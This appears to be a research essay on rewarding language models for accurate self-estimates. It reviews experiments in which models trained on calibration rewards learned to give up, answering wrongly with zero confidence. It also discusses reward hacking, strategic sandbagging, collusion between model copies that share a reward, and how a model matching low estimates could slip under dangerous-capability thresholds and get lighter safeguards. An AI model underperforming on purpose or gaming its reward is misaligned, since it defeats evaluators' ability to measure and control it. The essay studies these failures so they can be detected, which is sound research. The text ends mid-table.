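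People who predict their own actions usually care about the actions as well as the payment for predicting them. In *Predicting Own Action*, Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014) study a worker who states the chance that she will take a photograph by day or by night, before she knows the weather. In their example, a daytime photograph is worth 10 to her in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain, while a night photograph is worth 0, 5 and 8. The chances of sun, cloud and rain are 70%, 20% and 10%.

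Oka and colleagues prove that a reward leads every such worker to make a forecast she will then want to fulfil if and only if the reward is a strictly proper scoring rule. Her forecast is accurate, unlike those of Chan's forecaster, because her plan determines what she does, and changing only the stated number would make it wrong. But she may change the plan to make herself more predictable. Under their example scoring rule with a maximum reward of 5, she does best to work at night when it rains and to forecast a 90% chance of daytime work. If the maximum is 10, she does better to promise daytime work and go out even in the rain, although she values a night photograph 8 more.

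The average loss from such changes can't exceed the maximum reward for accuracy. The worker's interest in the photograph acts like a correctness reward, and a developer who increases the accuracy reward relative to the correctness reward takes the same risk. The main difference is that the worker can choose either action, whereas a model can fail on purpose but can't guarantee success.

In *Predicting Your Own Effort* (2012), Bacon, Chen and colleagues study a worker who helps to predict how long a job will take and can then take longer than necessary, but can't finish faster than best effort allows. Suppose the prediction is 8 days and the worker could finish in 5. If the penalty is the squared error, it is 9 for finishing on day 5 and zero for stalling until day 8. Bacon and colleagues show that the score must favour an accurate prediction of the average time and must also never improve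 when the job takes longer, whatever the prediction was.

A developer can meet both conditions by adding a fixed penalty for each day the job takes. If no job can take more than 10 days, a penalty of 20 a day is enough, because one more day of delay can never reduce the squared error by more than that. With a forecast of day 8, finishing on day 5 gives a total penalty of 109, and stalling until day 8 gives 160.

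The same reasoning applies to tests with partial credit. On a test out of 100, a reward of one per point is safe if the squared error of the prediction is weighted by 1/200 or less. The model from the previous section, which averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 4, would then earn 79.92 on average by predicting 80 and doing its best. It would earn at most 72 by predicting 72 and stopping at that score, which was the better choice under the full squared error.

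Bacon and colleagues also consider a manager who makes the prediction while the worker does the job. If the manager's score rewards accuracy and the worker's rewards beating the prediction, the two can agree on a long estimate and a slow pace, which benefits the worker and makes the manager's prediction perfect. Bacon and colleagues prevent this by requiring that the combined score also never improve with delay. Developers who train one copy of a model to estimate and another to do the task could make similar collusion possible if the copies share a reward.

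### A Soviet bonus for ambitious plans

Soviet planners faced a version of this problem with factories, which understated what they could produce in order to get easier targets. A reform that began in 1971 let each factory choose its own target and tied the bonus to the choice. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, set out the scheme in 1976 as a formula with three rates. The factory starts with a tentative target and a tentative bonus. It can then change the target, and the planned bonus rises or falls by β for each unit of change. After production, the factory gains α for each unit above its chosen target, or loses γ for each unit below it. The scheme works if

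0 < α < β < γ

Soviet standards required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it. Suppose the tentative target is 100 units with a bonus of 1,000 roubles, and the rates are 7, 10 and 13 roubles. The factory then receives these bonuses:

| Chosen target | Makes 80 | Makes 100 | Makes 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 800 | 940 | 1,080 |
| 100 | 740 | 1,000 | 1,140 |
| 120 | 680 | 940 | 1,200 |

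In every row the bonus rises with output, so a factory that chose a target of 80 and could make 120 would lose 280 roubles by stopping at 80. In every column the bonus is highest when the target matches the output, so a factory that knows what it will make earns the most by choosing that amount as its target. Weitzman shows that when output is uncertain, the best target is the one the factory will meet with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α). With these rates that probability is one half, so the best target is the factory's median output.

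A model rewarded in this way for points on a test would have no incentive to stop scoring once it reached a low prediction. It would learn to predict its median score rather than its average, but the median is still a useful estimate. The scheme is easy to transfer because it depends only on the prediction and the result, and because α stays positive however low the prediction is.

Weitzman also considers factories that can raise output by working harder, and finds that they will make up a shortfall if the effort for each extra unit costs them less than γ. Above the target, an extra unit pays only α. If each one takes effort worth 8 roubles, a factory with a target of 80 has no reason to exceed it, because the extra unit pays 7. It would have done better to choose 120 at the start, when each additional planned unit was worth 10. A model penalized for long answers could similarly have no reason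 to exceed a low estimate.

The scheme also had trouble over time because planners tended to base new targets on past results, so a factory that did well could expect a harder target later. Weitzman called this the ratchet principle and thought the reform would weaken the problem without removing it. Snowberger (1977), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse how factories and planners would respond to each other over two periods. In practice the scheme failed because factories expected an ambitious plan now to lead to harder targets later.

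The usual training of self-estimates has no ratchet, since the algorithm rewards each attempt separately and a good result on one doesn't lower the reward for the next. A model would have a ratchet-like reason to hold back only if it cared about what developers do with its results, and holding back for that reason is strategic sandbagging. Weitzman's paper is also a theoretical analysis, with only scattered reports on how factories behaved, so it supports the design of the formula better than it supports claims about how people respond to it.

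### People who make their predictions come true

Company managers publish forecasts of earnings that they partly control. In 1999 the accounting researcher Ron Kasznik found that firms which had issued annual forecasts made accounting choices that raised reported income when earnings would otherwise have fallen short. A model that deliberately failed after giving a low estimate would also be changing its result to fit a prediction. But the managers were adjusting upwards to meet forecasts that had turned out too high. They could do this because accounting rules leave some room for judgement, whereas a model with a reliable grader can't raise its score that way. Investors also care about earnings regardless of the forecast, so a wish to look profitable could explain some of the adjustment.

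A 1962 psychology experiment by Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith comes closer to deliberate failure. Over several rounds of a test of judging photographs, they gave people false scores that led some to expect failure. Some of these people then received a high score in the last round. When the experimenters invented a reason to repeat that round, people who had unexpectedly succeeded changed more of their answers than people who had expected to succeed and did, even though the high score gave them reason to think their answers were right. Attempts to replicate the effect had mixed results, so the experiment is weak evidence that people generally spoil a success to stay consistent with low expectations.

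The volunteers also hadn't learned to fail by being rewarded for it. Aronson and Carlsmith attributed their failures to the discomfort people feel when their performance contradicts what they believe about themselves. A model trained on the Brier score could learn to fail without such discomfort. The experimenters gave the volunteers their low expectations, whereas a model in training produces its own estimates and can learn to change them.

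Predictions can affect behaviour even when nobody is paid for accuracy. Psychologists have found in several settings that asking people whether they will do something makes them more likely to act as they predicted. A model might similarly fit its effort to an estimate it has just written, so it would be worth comparing its results with and without a request for an estimate, even before any training on the estimates begins.

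## Training experiments in which models learned to answer wrongly

A reward scheme can favor failure without any model discovering this. Tan and colleagues tested whether small models would discover it during training, using reward schemes that differed only in how they rewarded confidence. The models gave up on hard questions under some hackable schemes and on nearly all questions under others.

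The main experiments used Qwen 2.5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. BigMath and DeepMath contain maths problems. HotpotQA tests reading, and each question comes with ten passages, two of which are relevant. The fourth set is a modified version of HotpotQA with two passages removed from each question. Easy questions are missing two irrelevant passages, medium ones are missing one of each kind, and hard ones are missing both relevant passages, so the model has to answer from memory.

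In every run the model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty, and then a confidence from 0 to 100, called post-answer confidence. The prompt told the model that higher confidence would raise its score if the answer was right and lower it if the answer was wrong, and asked it to maximise its score. Training used a variant of GRPO with eight attempts per question. It adjusted the whole output, so it could change the answer as well as the confidence.

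### Accuracy under each scheme

The table gives Qwen 2.5's percentage accuracy on test questions. The first row is for the model after a short stage that taught it the output format. The hybrid in the last row is the non-hackable scheme with rewards of *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
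| Before reinforcement learning | 25.0 | 16.3 | 43.6 | 27.9 |
| Correctness only | 67.4 | 42.4 | 65.7 | 42.0 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and Brier, *k* = 2 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 28.6 |
| Correctness and log, weight 1 | 63.4 | 0.0 | 64.7 | 9.5 |
| Correctness and log, weight 0.19 | 66.6 | 43.3 | 65.4 | 41.9 |
| Correctness and Brier, *k* = 1 | 66.8 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 41.7 |
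| Brier-log hybrid | 66.8 | 26.4 | 64.4 | 40.1 |

Training on a calibration score alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on all four sets. On the easy third of BigMath, the original model solved 86% of the problems in one of the two prompt formats, but after training on the Brier score alone it solved 0.03%. Its expected calibration error across all of BigMath was about 0.005, which is the smallest confidence the training setup could record, so the model was stating 0 confidence on practically every problem and getting practically all of them wrong.

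The two log schemes with a correctness reward differ only in weight. At weight 1, accuracy fell to 9.5% on the modified HotpotQA and to zero on DeepMath. Neither drop occurred at weight 0.19, which makes the scheme non-hackable over the available confidence values. Damani and colleagues had seen a similar collapse on a toy task, where a model trained with the log score nearly always chose a nonexistent option with confidence 0.

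### Which questions the model gave up on

With *k* = 2, a model should in theory give up on any question it would get right less than half the time. On the modified HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness got 62.7% of easy questions right, 42.5% of medium ones and 21.0% of hard ones. The model trained with *k* = 2 got 53.0%, 23.2% and 9.6%. It therefore gave 16% fewer correct answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones.

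If all the questions in a group were equally difficult for the model, the prediction would be no loss on the easy group and a total loss on the other two. The actual losses rise with difficulty but show no sharp break at one half, which is roughly what one would expect if the groups mix questions the model nearly always gets right with questions it rarely does. A strict test would need the model's success rate on each question. Tan and colleagues could calculate this from the 16 answers they sampled per question, but they report accuracy only by group.

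Their tables suggest that giving up raised the reward. The average reward under this scheme is accuracy minus twice the Brier score, which comes to 0.049 for the model trained on it. The models trained on non-hackable schemes that reward confidence got 40% to 42% of the questions right, but the best of them would have earned only 0.013 under this scheme. The model that gave up earned more than the model trained at *k* = 1 did on medium and hard questions, and slightly less on easy ones (0.180 against 0.185). So it lost accuracy mainly where losing it raised the reward.

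The same calculation helps explain why the *k* = 2 reward affected the four sets so differently. The sets differ in how much reward an honest model could earn by trying. Under the *k* = 2 reward, the model trained at *k* = 1 would average 0.36 on BigMath, 0.18 on HotpotQA, 0.01 on the modified HotpotQA and −0.04 on DeepMath, while giving up on every question earns about 0. The model trained at *k* = 2 kept its accuracy on BigMath and HotpotQA, lost about a third of it on the modified HotpotQA, and collapsed on DeepMath, where none of the models that kept trying would have averaged above zero. Starting accuracy doesn't explain these differences, since it was lower on BigMath than on the modified HotpotQA, yet BigMath accuracy didn't fall.

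The BigMath result remains puzzling. On the hardest third of the problems, the model trained with *k* = 2 scored about −0.10 on average, so it would have done better to give up on all of them. Yet its accuracy there was 31.9%, close to the 32.3% of the model trained only for correctness. Perhaps it rarely produced a refusal for training to reinforce, or couldn't identify the hopeless problems well enough. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when hacking occurs to future work.

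### What the wrong answers look like

The model mostly fails openly. Tan and colleagues print its responses to three questions from the last training step of the *k* = 2 run on the modified HotpotQA. They picked these questions by hand as typical of the model's behavior.

On the first question, the model names the same company in all eight attempts, with a confidence of 60 or 70. On the third, it gives variations on "Unknown" or "Not provided" all eight times, with confidence 0. The second question shows the shift from answering to declining in progress. The model declines six times with confidence 0 and twice guesses "Hog", which was apparently wrong, with confidence 60 and 70. The guesses would score about −0.72 and −0.97, and the refusals almost exactly 0, so training on that group makes the model more likely to refuse and less likely to guess.

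A developer who read these answers would notice the problem at once, but might be pleased if they looked only at calibration. On the modified HotpotQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.064 for the non-hackable scheme with *k* = 1 to 0.041 for *k* = 2 and 0.024 for the log scheme that had cut accuracy to 9.5%. The models also seemed to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is usually measured by the chance that a random right answer carries a higher confidence than a random wrong one, which rose from 0.75 to 0.89 and 0.97 across the same three schemes. A refusal with confidence 0 is a wrong answer that is very easy to recognise, so producing more of them raises this score.

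Overall accuracy would have been little help either. The model trained with *k* = 2 started at 27.9% and finished at 28.6%. Its accuracy rose by 9 points on easy questions but fell on medium and hard ones. This is close to the case Tan and colleagues warn about in their theory, where rising overall accuracy hides the questions a model has abandoned. Only a comparison with a model trained for correctness alone reveals the 13 points it failed to gain.

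### Two other models

Tan and colleagues repeated the modified HotpotQA experiments on Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) and a small version of Gemma 4. For these models, they also had another language model judge whether each response was a refusal to answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model and difficulty | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, *k* = 2 | Correct answers lost | Declined, correctness only | Declined, *k* = 2 |
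|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, easy | 66.6 | 64.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3, medium | 43.4 | 32.2 | 26 | 2.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 3, hard | 21.3 | 13.8 | 35 | 6.0 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4, easy | 63.5 | 60.8 | 4 | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 4, medium | 38.9 | 21.9 | 44 | 0.3 | 49.9 |
| Gemma 4, hard | 16.9 | 6.7 | 60 | 0.3 | 67.3 |

These refusal rates allow a rough check on the threshold of one half. On medium questions, Qwen 3 declined about 30 points more often under *k* = 2 and lost about 11 points of accuracy. If the extra refusals caused the whole loss, Qwen 3 would have answered about 38% of the additional questions it declined correctly had it tried. The same calculation gives 16% for Qwen 3's hard questions, and 34% and 15% for Gemma's medium and hard ones. All four estimates are below one half, as the theory predicts. The estimates for easy questions are 56% for Qwen 3 and 25% for Gemma, but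 the Qwen 3 figure is based on a difference of only a few points.

With a calibration score alone, both models' accuracy again fell to almost zero, and the judge found that they declined to answer at least 94% of the time. A second judge found that they declined at least 97% of the time. Only the few per cent of responses that attempted an answer could be concealed failures, in which a model writes a plausible answer that it has reason to think is wrong, and nothing suggests that they were.

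Other results fit the theory less well. The log scheme with weight 1 should encourage more giving up than *k* = 2, because its threshold is about 65%. It did so in Qwen 3 but not in Gemma, which got 42.0% of questions right and declined only 4%. Gemma was trained for only 60 steps, and its correctness-only run did worse than all its runs under non-hackable schemes with a confidence reward, so that run is a poor baseline. On DeepMath, neither hackable scheme with a correctness reward led Qwen 3 to give up. It got 78.7% of problems right with the log scheme and 69.1% with *k* = 2, and declined less than 1% of the time. A model that can solve most of the problems has less to gain from giving up, which may be why Qwen 3 did not collapse on DeepMath as Qwen 2.5 did.

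Before any of this training, Qwen 3 already declined 27% of the hard questions and Gemma 42%. Training for correctness alone nearly eliminated refusals in both models. In Qwen 3, the non-hackable scheme with *k* = 1 left the refusal rate almost unchanged, at 25%, and *k* = 2 doubled it. This is consistent with the small margin between right and wrong answers at low confidence when *k* = 1.

### Deliberate failure, lost skill or broken training

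Tan and colleagues describe the model as choosing harder problems to answer wrongly. The choice does follow difficulty, and it raises the reward. But the printed examples include the model's answers and confidences without its reasoning, so readers can't tell whether it knew an answer and withheld it. "Giving up" is the safer description, though the behavior still counts as confidence reward hacking.

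Giving up is also sensible on some questions. The hard questions in the modified HotpotQA lack the passages that contain the answer, and many developers would prefer "Unknown" to a guess that is right one time in five. This reason doesn't apply to the easy questions, which keep both relevant passages, and it applies even less to the maths problems.

The gap between the trained models overstates any sandbagging, because much of it is skill that one of them never acquired. On medium questions in the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 scored 27.3% before reinforcement learning, 42.5% after training for correctness and 23.2% after training with *k* = 2. Only about 4 of the 19 points between the trained models are a drop from the starting score. The rest are gains the *k* = 2 model didn't make, perhaps because it stopped attempting the questions it needed to practise on.

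In the collapses, by contrast, the models fell far below their initial performance, but the experiments don't establish whether they still had the ability to do better. Brief training for correctness alone, or a prompt that insisted on a guess, might have quickly restored their performance. If it didn't recover, the training would have damaged the models rather than taught them to hold back.

Unstable training can also make accuracy collapse. Two Llama models that Tan and colleagues trained on BigMath learned for a while and then collapsed under every reward scheme tested, including non-hackable ones and, for the larger model, a reward for correctness alone. One Gemma run under a non-hackable scheme fell to zero accuracy, but a rerun with the same settings didn't. Since the main results appear to rest on one run for each combination of model, questions and reward, a single drop in accuracy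 is weak evidence that the reward caused it.

Instability is still a poor explanation for the failures under hackable schemes. When the Gemma run broke down, its formatting reward fell to zero along with its accuracy, but the Qwen 2.5 models that stopped answering still produced well-formed output more than 99% of the time. They gave their wrong answers with a confidence near 0, which is the response that the reward favours. All three models also ended up responding this way on every set of questions when the reward was a calibration score alone.

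### The non-hackable scheme that lost accuracy

On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 reached 26.4% accuracy when trained with the Brier-log hybrid, against 42.4% when trained for correctness alone. This drop in accuracy doesn't follow difficulty in the way the others do. The hybrid-trained model gave 38% fewer correct answers on easy problems, 43% fewer on medium ones and 30% fewer on hard ones. However, DeepMath's labels don't measure difficulty well, because the model trained for correctness alone did slightly better on hard problems than on medium ones.

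Slow learning is one possible cause. At the start of training the model was right 16% of the time and stated an average confidence of about 90%. The hybrid penalises confident errors severely, so training favours responses with low confidence. Those responses are right less often, and Tan and colleagues suggest that this leaves the model with fewer correct answers to learn from. The scheme also rewards recovery only weakly, because at low confidence a right answer scores only about *c* more than a wrong one, half the margin under the Brier scheme with *k* = 1. Accuracy still rose by 10 points over the run, so the model was learning.

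The more general explanation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) is that training for accuracy and training for calibration push a model's parameters in conflicting directions. Neither explanation has been tested directly on this run, and nobody measured how often Qwen 2.5 declined to answer in it. The hybrid scheme doesn't always cause the loss, since Qwen 3 reached 74.2% accuracy on DeepMath under the same scheme, with almost no refusals.

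### Estimates stated before the attempt

All of these models answered first and reported their confidence afterwards. They learned to give an answer that was sure to be wrong and then to report their confidence in it accurately. This differs from a model that first estimates it will score 30% and then does badly to match that estimate.

No published experiment appears to have a model state an estimate first and then learn to degrade its attempt to match it. Most researchers have not built the set-up that would reveal this behavior. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes recent training methods as asking for a confidence after the answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) comes closer because it concerns an agent's predictions of whether it will eventually succeed at a long task. It finds that earlier work on training calibration scored only single outputs. Yang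 and colleagues train a decision made before the attempt, but the model chooses whether to solve or delegate and doesn't state a number that its attempt could then match.

An accident in Tan and colleagues' experiments bears indirectly on whether models sandbag to match low self-estimates. In several runs on the modified HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5's average stated confidence settled near 10 out of 100 and stayed there for hundreds of steps. The model seems to have misread the scale as running from 0 to 10, since its written analysis often expressed great confidence in the answer. Its estimates were therefore far too low. A model inclined to make low estimates come true could have started failing, but Qwen 2.5's accuracy kept improving.

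However, the reward schemes in those runs were all non-hackable. With *k* = 1, the reward at a stated confidence of 10 is about 0.20 for a right answer and about −0.01 for a wrong one, so the model still does better by answering correctly. With *k* = 2, the rewards would be about −0.61 and −0.02, so it would do better by answering wrongly. Tan and colleagues report no run in which confidence stayed at 10 under that reward.

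## Training experiments in which accuracy held, or fell for other reasons

A reward for accurate self-estimates doesn't always reduce accuracy, and when accuracy does fall, the reward may not be favouring failure. Damani and colleagues ran the best-known experiments in which accuracy held. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses a correctness reward minus the Brier score. This is the *k* = 1 scheme, under which failing never earns more than succeeding. They compared it with training for correctness alone on three open models:

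| Model and test | Accuracy, correctness only (%) | Accuracy, RLCR (%) | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9 | 72.7 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7 | 61.3 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7 | 61.8 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

RLCR's accuracy is lower in every row, but always by less than one point, and the HotpotQA test has only 1,000 questions. A model that had learned to give up on questions with missing passages could also still have done well on this test, because every test question included both relevant passages, whereas two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions lacked one or both.

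That limitation matters more for their trial of the logarithmic score, which does favour failure on hard questions. The model trained with it got 59.5% on the same test, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and the size of the model. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller model with the same reward on a similar mix of questions, and its accuracy fell to 20% even on questions with both passages. The two experiments therefore differ in more than how they tested for giving up.

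In Damani and colleagues' toy task, the logarithmic score did cause a collapse. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. The prompt said it could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure, so it didn't have to discover refusal. A model trained with the Brier version kept guessing and was right only 34.4% of the time, so the task was also hard enough to make refusal worthwhile.

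In another of their trials, they took the model already trained for correctness and continued training it on the Brier score alone. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the same reward only to the tokens in which the model analyses its uncertainty and states its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. Both runs started from the same model, so the collapse came from letting the confidence reward change the answers.

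### An agent that estimates its chances at every step

In these experiments the model finished its answer before stating its confidence, but *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* studies an agent that keeps working after it gives an estimate. Qwen2.5-7B carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator. At each step it chose an action and then stated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. Training with each of four versions of a confidence reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. After this training, the agent completed 18.9% to 20.3% of its tasks, compared with 20.1% before training and 18.8% after training without a confidence reward.

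All four versions combine a Brier reward, an equally weighted reward for success, a small bonus for correct formatting, and a term that affects how spread out the estimates are. In the simplest version this term is 0.4*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at an estimate of 50%. Because this term depends only on the estimate, success is still worth 2*q* more than failure, as in RLCR, and the agent never gains by failing.

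However, the extra term makes honest estimates less rewarding. If the true chance of success is *p*, the estimate that earns the most reward is (*p* + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent that is certain to fail does best by stating about 14%. The results roughly fit this formula. Only 5.7% of the agent's steps belonged to successful attempts. At that rate, the formula gives an average estimate of 18%, and the agent's average was 16%.

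Two versions give extra weight to whichever outcome is rarer among six attempts at the same task. As written, this can break the no-hacking condition. If five of the six attempts succeed, the Brier reward for the failure is tripled, so a failure with confidence 0 earns 3, while a success with full confidence earns 1.6. Success rates held up in these versions too, perhaps because the agent rarely succeeded often enough for a failure to earn more than a success.

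The steady success rate is only weak evidence that the confidence reward is harmless. Training without that reward didn't improve success either, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reward prevents gains, and missed gains were most of the damage in the *k* = 2 runs of Tan and colleagues. Each version was also trained only once. The result from TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, is more reassuring, because success there rose from 14.6% to 26.2% with the simplest version of the reward.

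Much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average estimate in ALFWorld fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. It also got better at recognising early which tasks it would fail.

If an agent tried less hard when its first estimate was low, then among several attempts at the same task, those with lower first estimates should fail more often. In the paper's ALFWorld measurements, first estimates were no better than chance at separating failed attempts from successful ones, before or after training. In TextWorld, they separated the two better after training. The agent may have become better at foreseeing failure, or its effort may have begun to follow its estimates. Its success rate also rose, which makes the second explanation less likely, but the experiment can't rule it out.

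### Rewarding a model for declining

Developers may want a model to decline when a wrong action could do damage, such as corrupting a database. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an amount *b* in between for a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know". Ordinary training can still produce a model that never attempts the task, even though success earns the most.

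They first showed this in a maze, using a small neural network rather than a language model. The network could look for a goal or walk to an easily reached safe square, and hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. They trained it with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. With *b* at 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it still had some success but soon stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or more, it quickly learned to go to the safe square every time.

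The network began with a success rate of about 20%, so a fallback worth 0.3 earned more than trying. With practice, trying could have earned more, but by then the network had almost stopped doing it. If *S*, *F* and *E* are the chances of success, fallback and error, the average reward is

*S* + *bF*

Training methods of this kind, called policy gradients, learn from each outcome in proportion to how often it occurs. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient (the direction and size of the update) shrinks towards zero as one outcome approaches certainty. Suppose a model picks directly among the three outcomes, with a 0.1% chance of success, 0.1% of error and 99.8% of fallback. If *b* is 0.4, the gradient towards success is only about 0.0006.

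Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − *b*) ln *S* + *b* ln(1 − *E*)

The logarithm divides the gradient for success by the chance of success, which cancels the factor that made the gradient vanish. In the same example, the gradient is about 0.6, a thousand times larger than without the logarithm. In practice, the algorithm splits a fixed amount of credit among the successful attempts in a group, so if only one attempt succeeds, it gets a lot of the credit.

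The group still has to contain a success, and with a 0.1% chance per attempt, only about 3% of groups of 32 would. GracefulRL collapsed in the maze when *b* was 0.8 and each update used 16 or 32 attempts, though it kept some success with 64. The proofs cover the exact gradient, not estimates from a limited number of attempts.

The new objective also changes the behaviour that training aims for. Suppose a model can solve a question 10% of the time and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. With *b* at 0.8, it gets the highest average reward by always declining. Under the new objective, it does best by answering about 22% of the time, which gives an error rate of 20%. Whenever the chance of success is below *b*, such a model does best by answering just often enough to be wrong a fraction 1 − *b* of the time. It therefore keeps practising on hard questions but makes some errors.

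Arora and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems, with a line in each prompt telling it how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, a hard school competition, switching from the most optimistic line to the most cautious cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered success by 3.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of the answers the model stopped giving would therefore have been right. But at most 20.9% of its answers were right under the most optimistic line, so it lost at least a seventh of its correct answers.

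Ordinary training also made language models collapse. With the fallback reward *b* at 0.4, a smaller Qwen3 model trained with RLOO declined every maths problem in its training set. At 0.5, a model playing Minesweeper always took the fallback of avoiding mines without finishing the board. A model trained with GracefulRL and the same fallback reward finished 77.4% of boards and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% after training with no fallback reward.

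### When RLCR lost accuracy

Later experiments with RLCR have not always matched the original results. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that Qwen3-8B scored 32.8% on AIME 2024 after RLCR training and 40.0% after training for correctness alone, a difference of about two of the test's 30 problems. On a set of coding problems, the scores were 26.7% and 32.0%. The paper attributes the lower scores to the conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. But RLCR did better than correctness-only training on three of the five maths tests, and its average across all five was only 0.9 points lower.

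Arora and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with RLCR. The model's accuracy on AIME peaked at around step 400 and then fell, while its Brier score kept improving. They compared GracefulRL with the RLCR checkpoint from step 800, which they had chosen by its reward on easier problems, so the comparison may somewhat understate RLCR's performance.

RLCR doesn't reward giving up, although falling accuracy with improving calibration looks like reward hacking. But it gives a model only a weak incentive to get better at hard questions. If a model honestly reports its chance of success, its average reward is the square of that chance, so a fall from 20% to 10% lowers the reward by only 0.03. With a plain correctness reward, the same fall would lower it by 0.10. Other pressures in training could therefore lower accuracy on hard questions while reducing the model's reward only slightly.

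### Telling the causes apart

A fall in accuracy could have any of these causes:

- *Reward for failing*: the reward scheme gives more for failing with a low estimate than for trying.
- *Forgetting*: training has removed a skill the model had.
- *Interference*: learning to state confidence gets in the way of learning to answer.
- *Collapse into declining*: success would earn the most, but the model stopped trying before it became good enough.

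Developers should first check whether the grader can parse the answers. Tan and colleagues, for example, trace an odd calibration result for Qwen3 on DeepMath to a high rate of badly formatted output. Developers can then tell the two causes in each pair apart with one measurement.

| Causes to separate | Measurement | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for failing and forgetting | Accuracy after brief retraining for correctness alone | A quick recovery points to a reward for failing |
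| Reward for failing and interference | Reward that a model which keeps trying would earn under the same scheme | If it earns less than the model that fails, the scheme rewards failing |
| Reward for failing and collapse into declining | The same comparison, using the most capable model available | If the capable model earns more than one that always declines, the cause is collapse |
| Forgetting and interference | Accuracy compared with the model before training | A fall below the starting level points to forgetting |
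| Forgetting and collapse into declining | Accuracy when the prompt forbids declining | A recovery points to collapse |
| Interference and collapse into declining | Share of questions the model declines | A large rise points to collapse |

In Minesweeper, always taking the fallback earned a reward of 0.5, while the model trained with GracefulRL would have earned about 0.86 under the same scheme. The model that always declined had therefore got stuck on a worse strategy. On DeepMath with *k* = 2, none of the models that kept trying would have earned more than the one that gave up, so the scheme did reward failure. This comparison requires the model that keeps trying to have accurate confidence, because an overconfident one would earn too little and make failure look better rewarded than it is.

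Qwen3-8B scored 25.8% on AIME 2024 before training, and RLCR raised that by 7 points, about half the gain from training for correctness alone. A smaller gain fits interference better than forgetting. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also reports average maths accuracy of 60.8% when the answer and the confidence received separate credit and 57.3% when they didn't. Forgetting still has to be checked when training targets only the self-estimate, so Yang and colleagues measure problem-solving separately.

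Damani and colleagues trained one model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis and then on maths. On other subjects its accuracy was 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. They first suspected forgetting, then found from its outputs that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and put an unrelated number in the answer field. This could easily be mistaken for sandbagging, but adding a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. The wrong answers had also lowered its average reward under the RLCR formula, from about 0.25 to 0.20, so they brought it no benefit.

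A prompt may not bring back a skill that the model has strongly learned to withhold. Brief retraining is a better test if accuracy returns much faster than the model first learned the skill. The causes can also occur together, because a model that declines hard questions gets no practice on them and may later be unable to solve them.

These measurements narrow down the possible causes of the unexplained loss in the DeepMath run that Tan and colleagues trained with the Brier-log hybrid. Accuracy rose during training, so forgetting is unlikely, and the scheme doesn't reward failure. The remaining explanations are interference and a partial collapse into declining to answer. The share of problems the model declined would help distinguish between them.

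## What matching low estimates would do to tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to decide how tightly to guard a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because of these abilities, OpenAI applied safeguards even to internal use. It encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all its work with tools, and paused internal projects that didn't yet comply.

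If a model like this had learned to fail wherever it predicted failure, its score could fall below the level that triggers such protections. Its estimates could also mislead evaluators who use self-estimates to decide where to test most thoroughly. If the model predicted failure on hacking tasks, they would test it less thoroughly on those tasks.

### A check that finds nothing

Suppose a developer applies strict safeguards to any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A model predicts that it will solve 30% and then does, so it gets lighter safeguards. The accurate prediction also makes the score look more trustworthy. The developer later trains the model on a few worked solutions, and it solves 70%. Because the prediction matched the first score, the developer couldn't tell from comparing them that the model was capable of more, and finds this out only by testing it after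 the training.

Four imaginary models show what the comparison can catch. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Predicts | Scores | Scores after further training | Prediction minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with accurate estimates | 30 | 30 | 33 | 0 |
| Able, but fails to match its estimate | 30 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Able, but underconfident | 30 | 70 | 72 | −40 |
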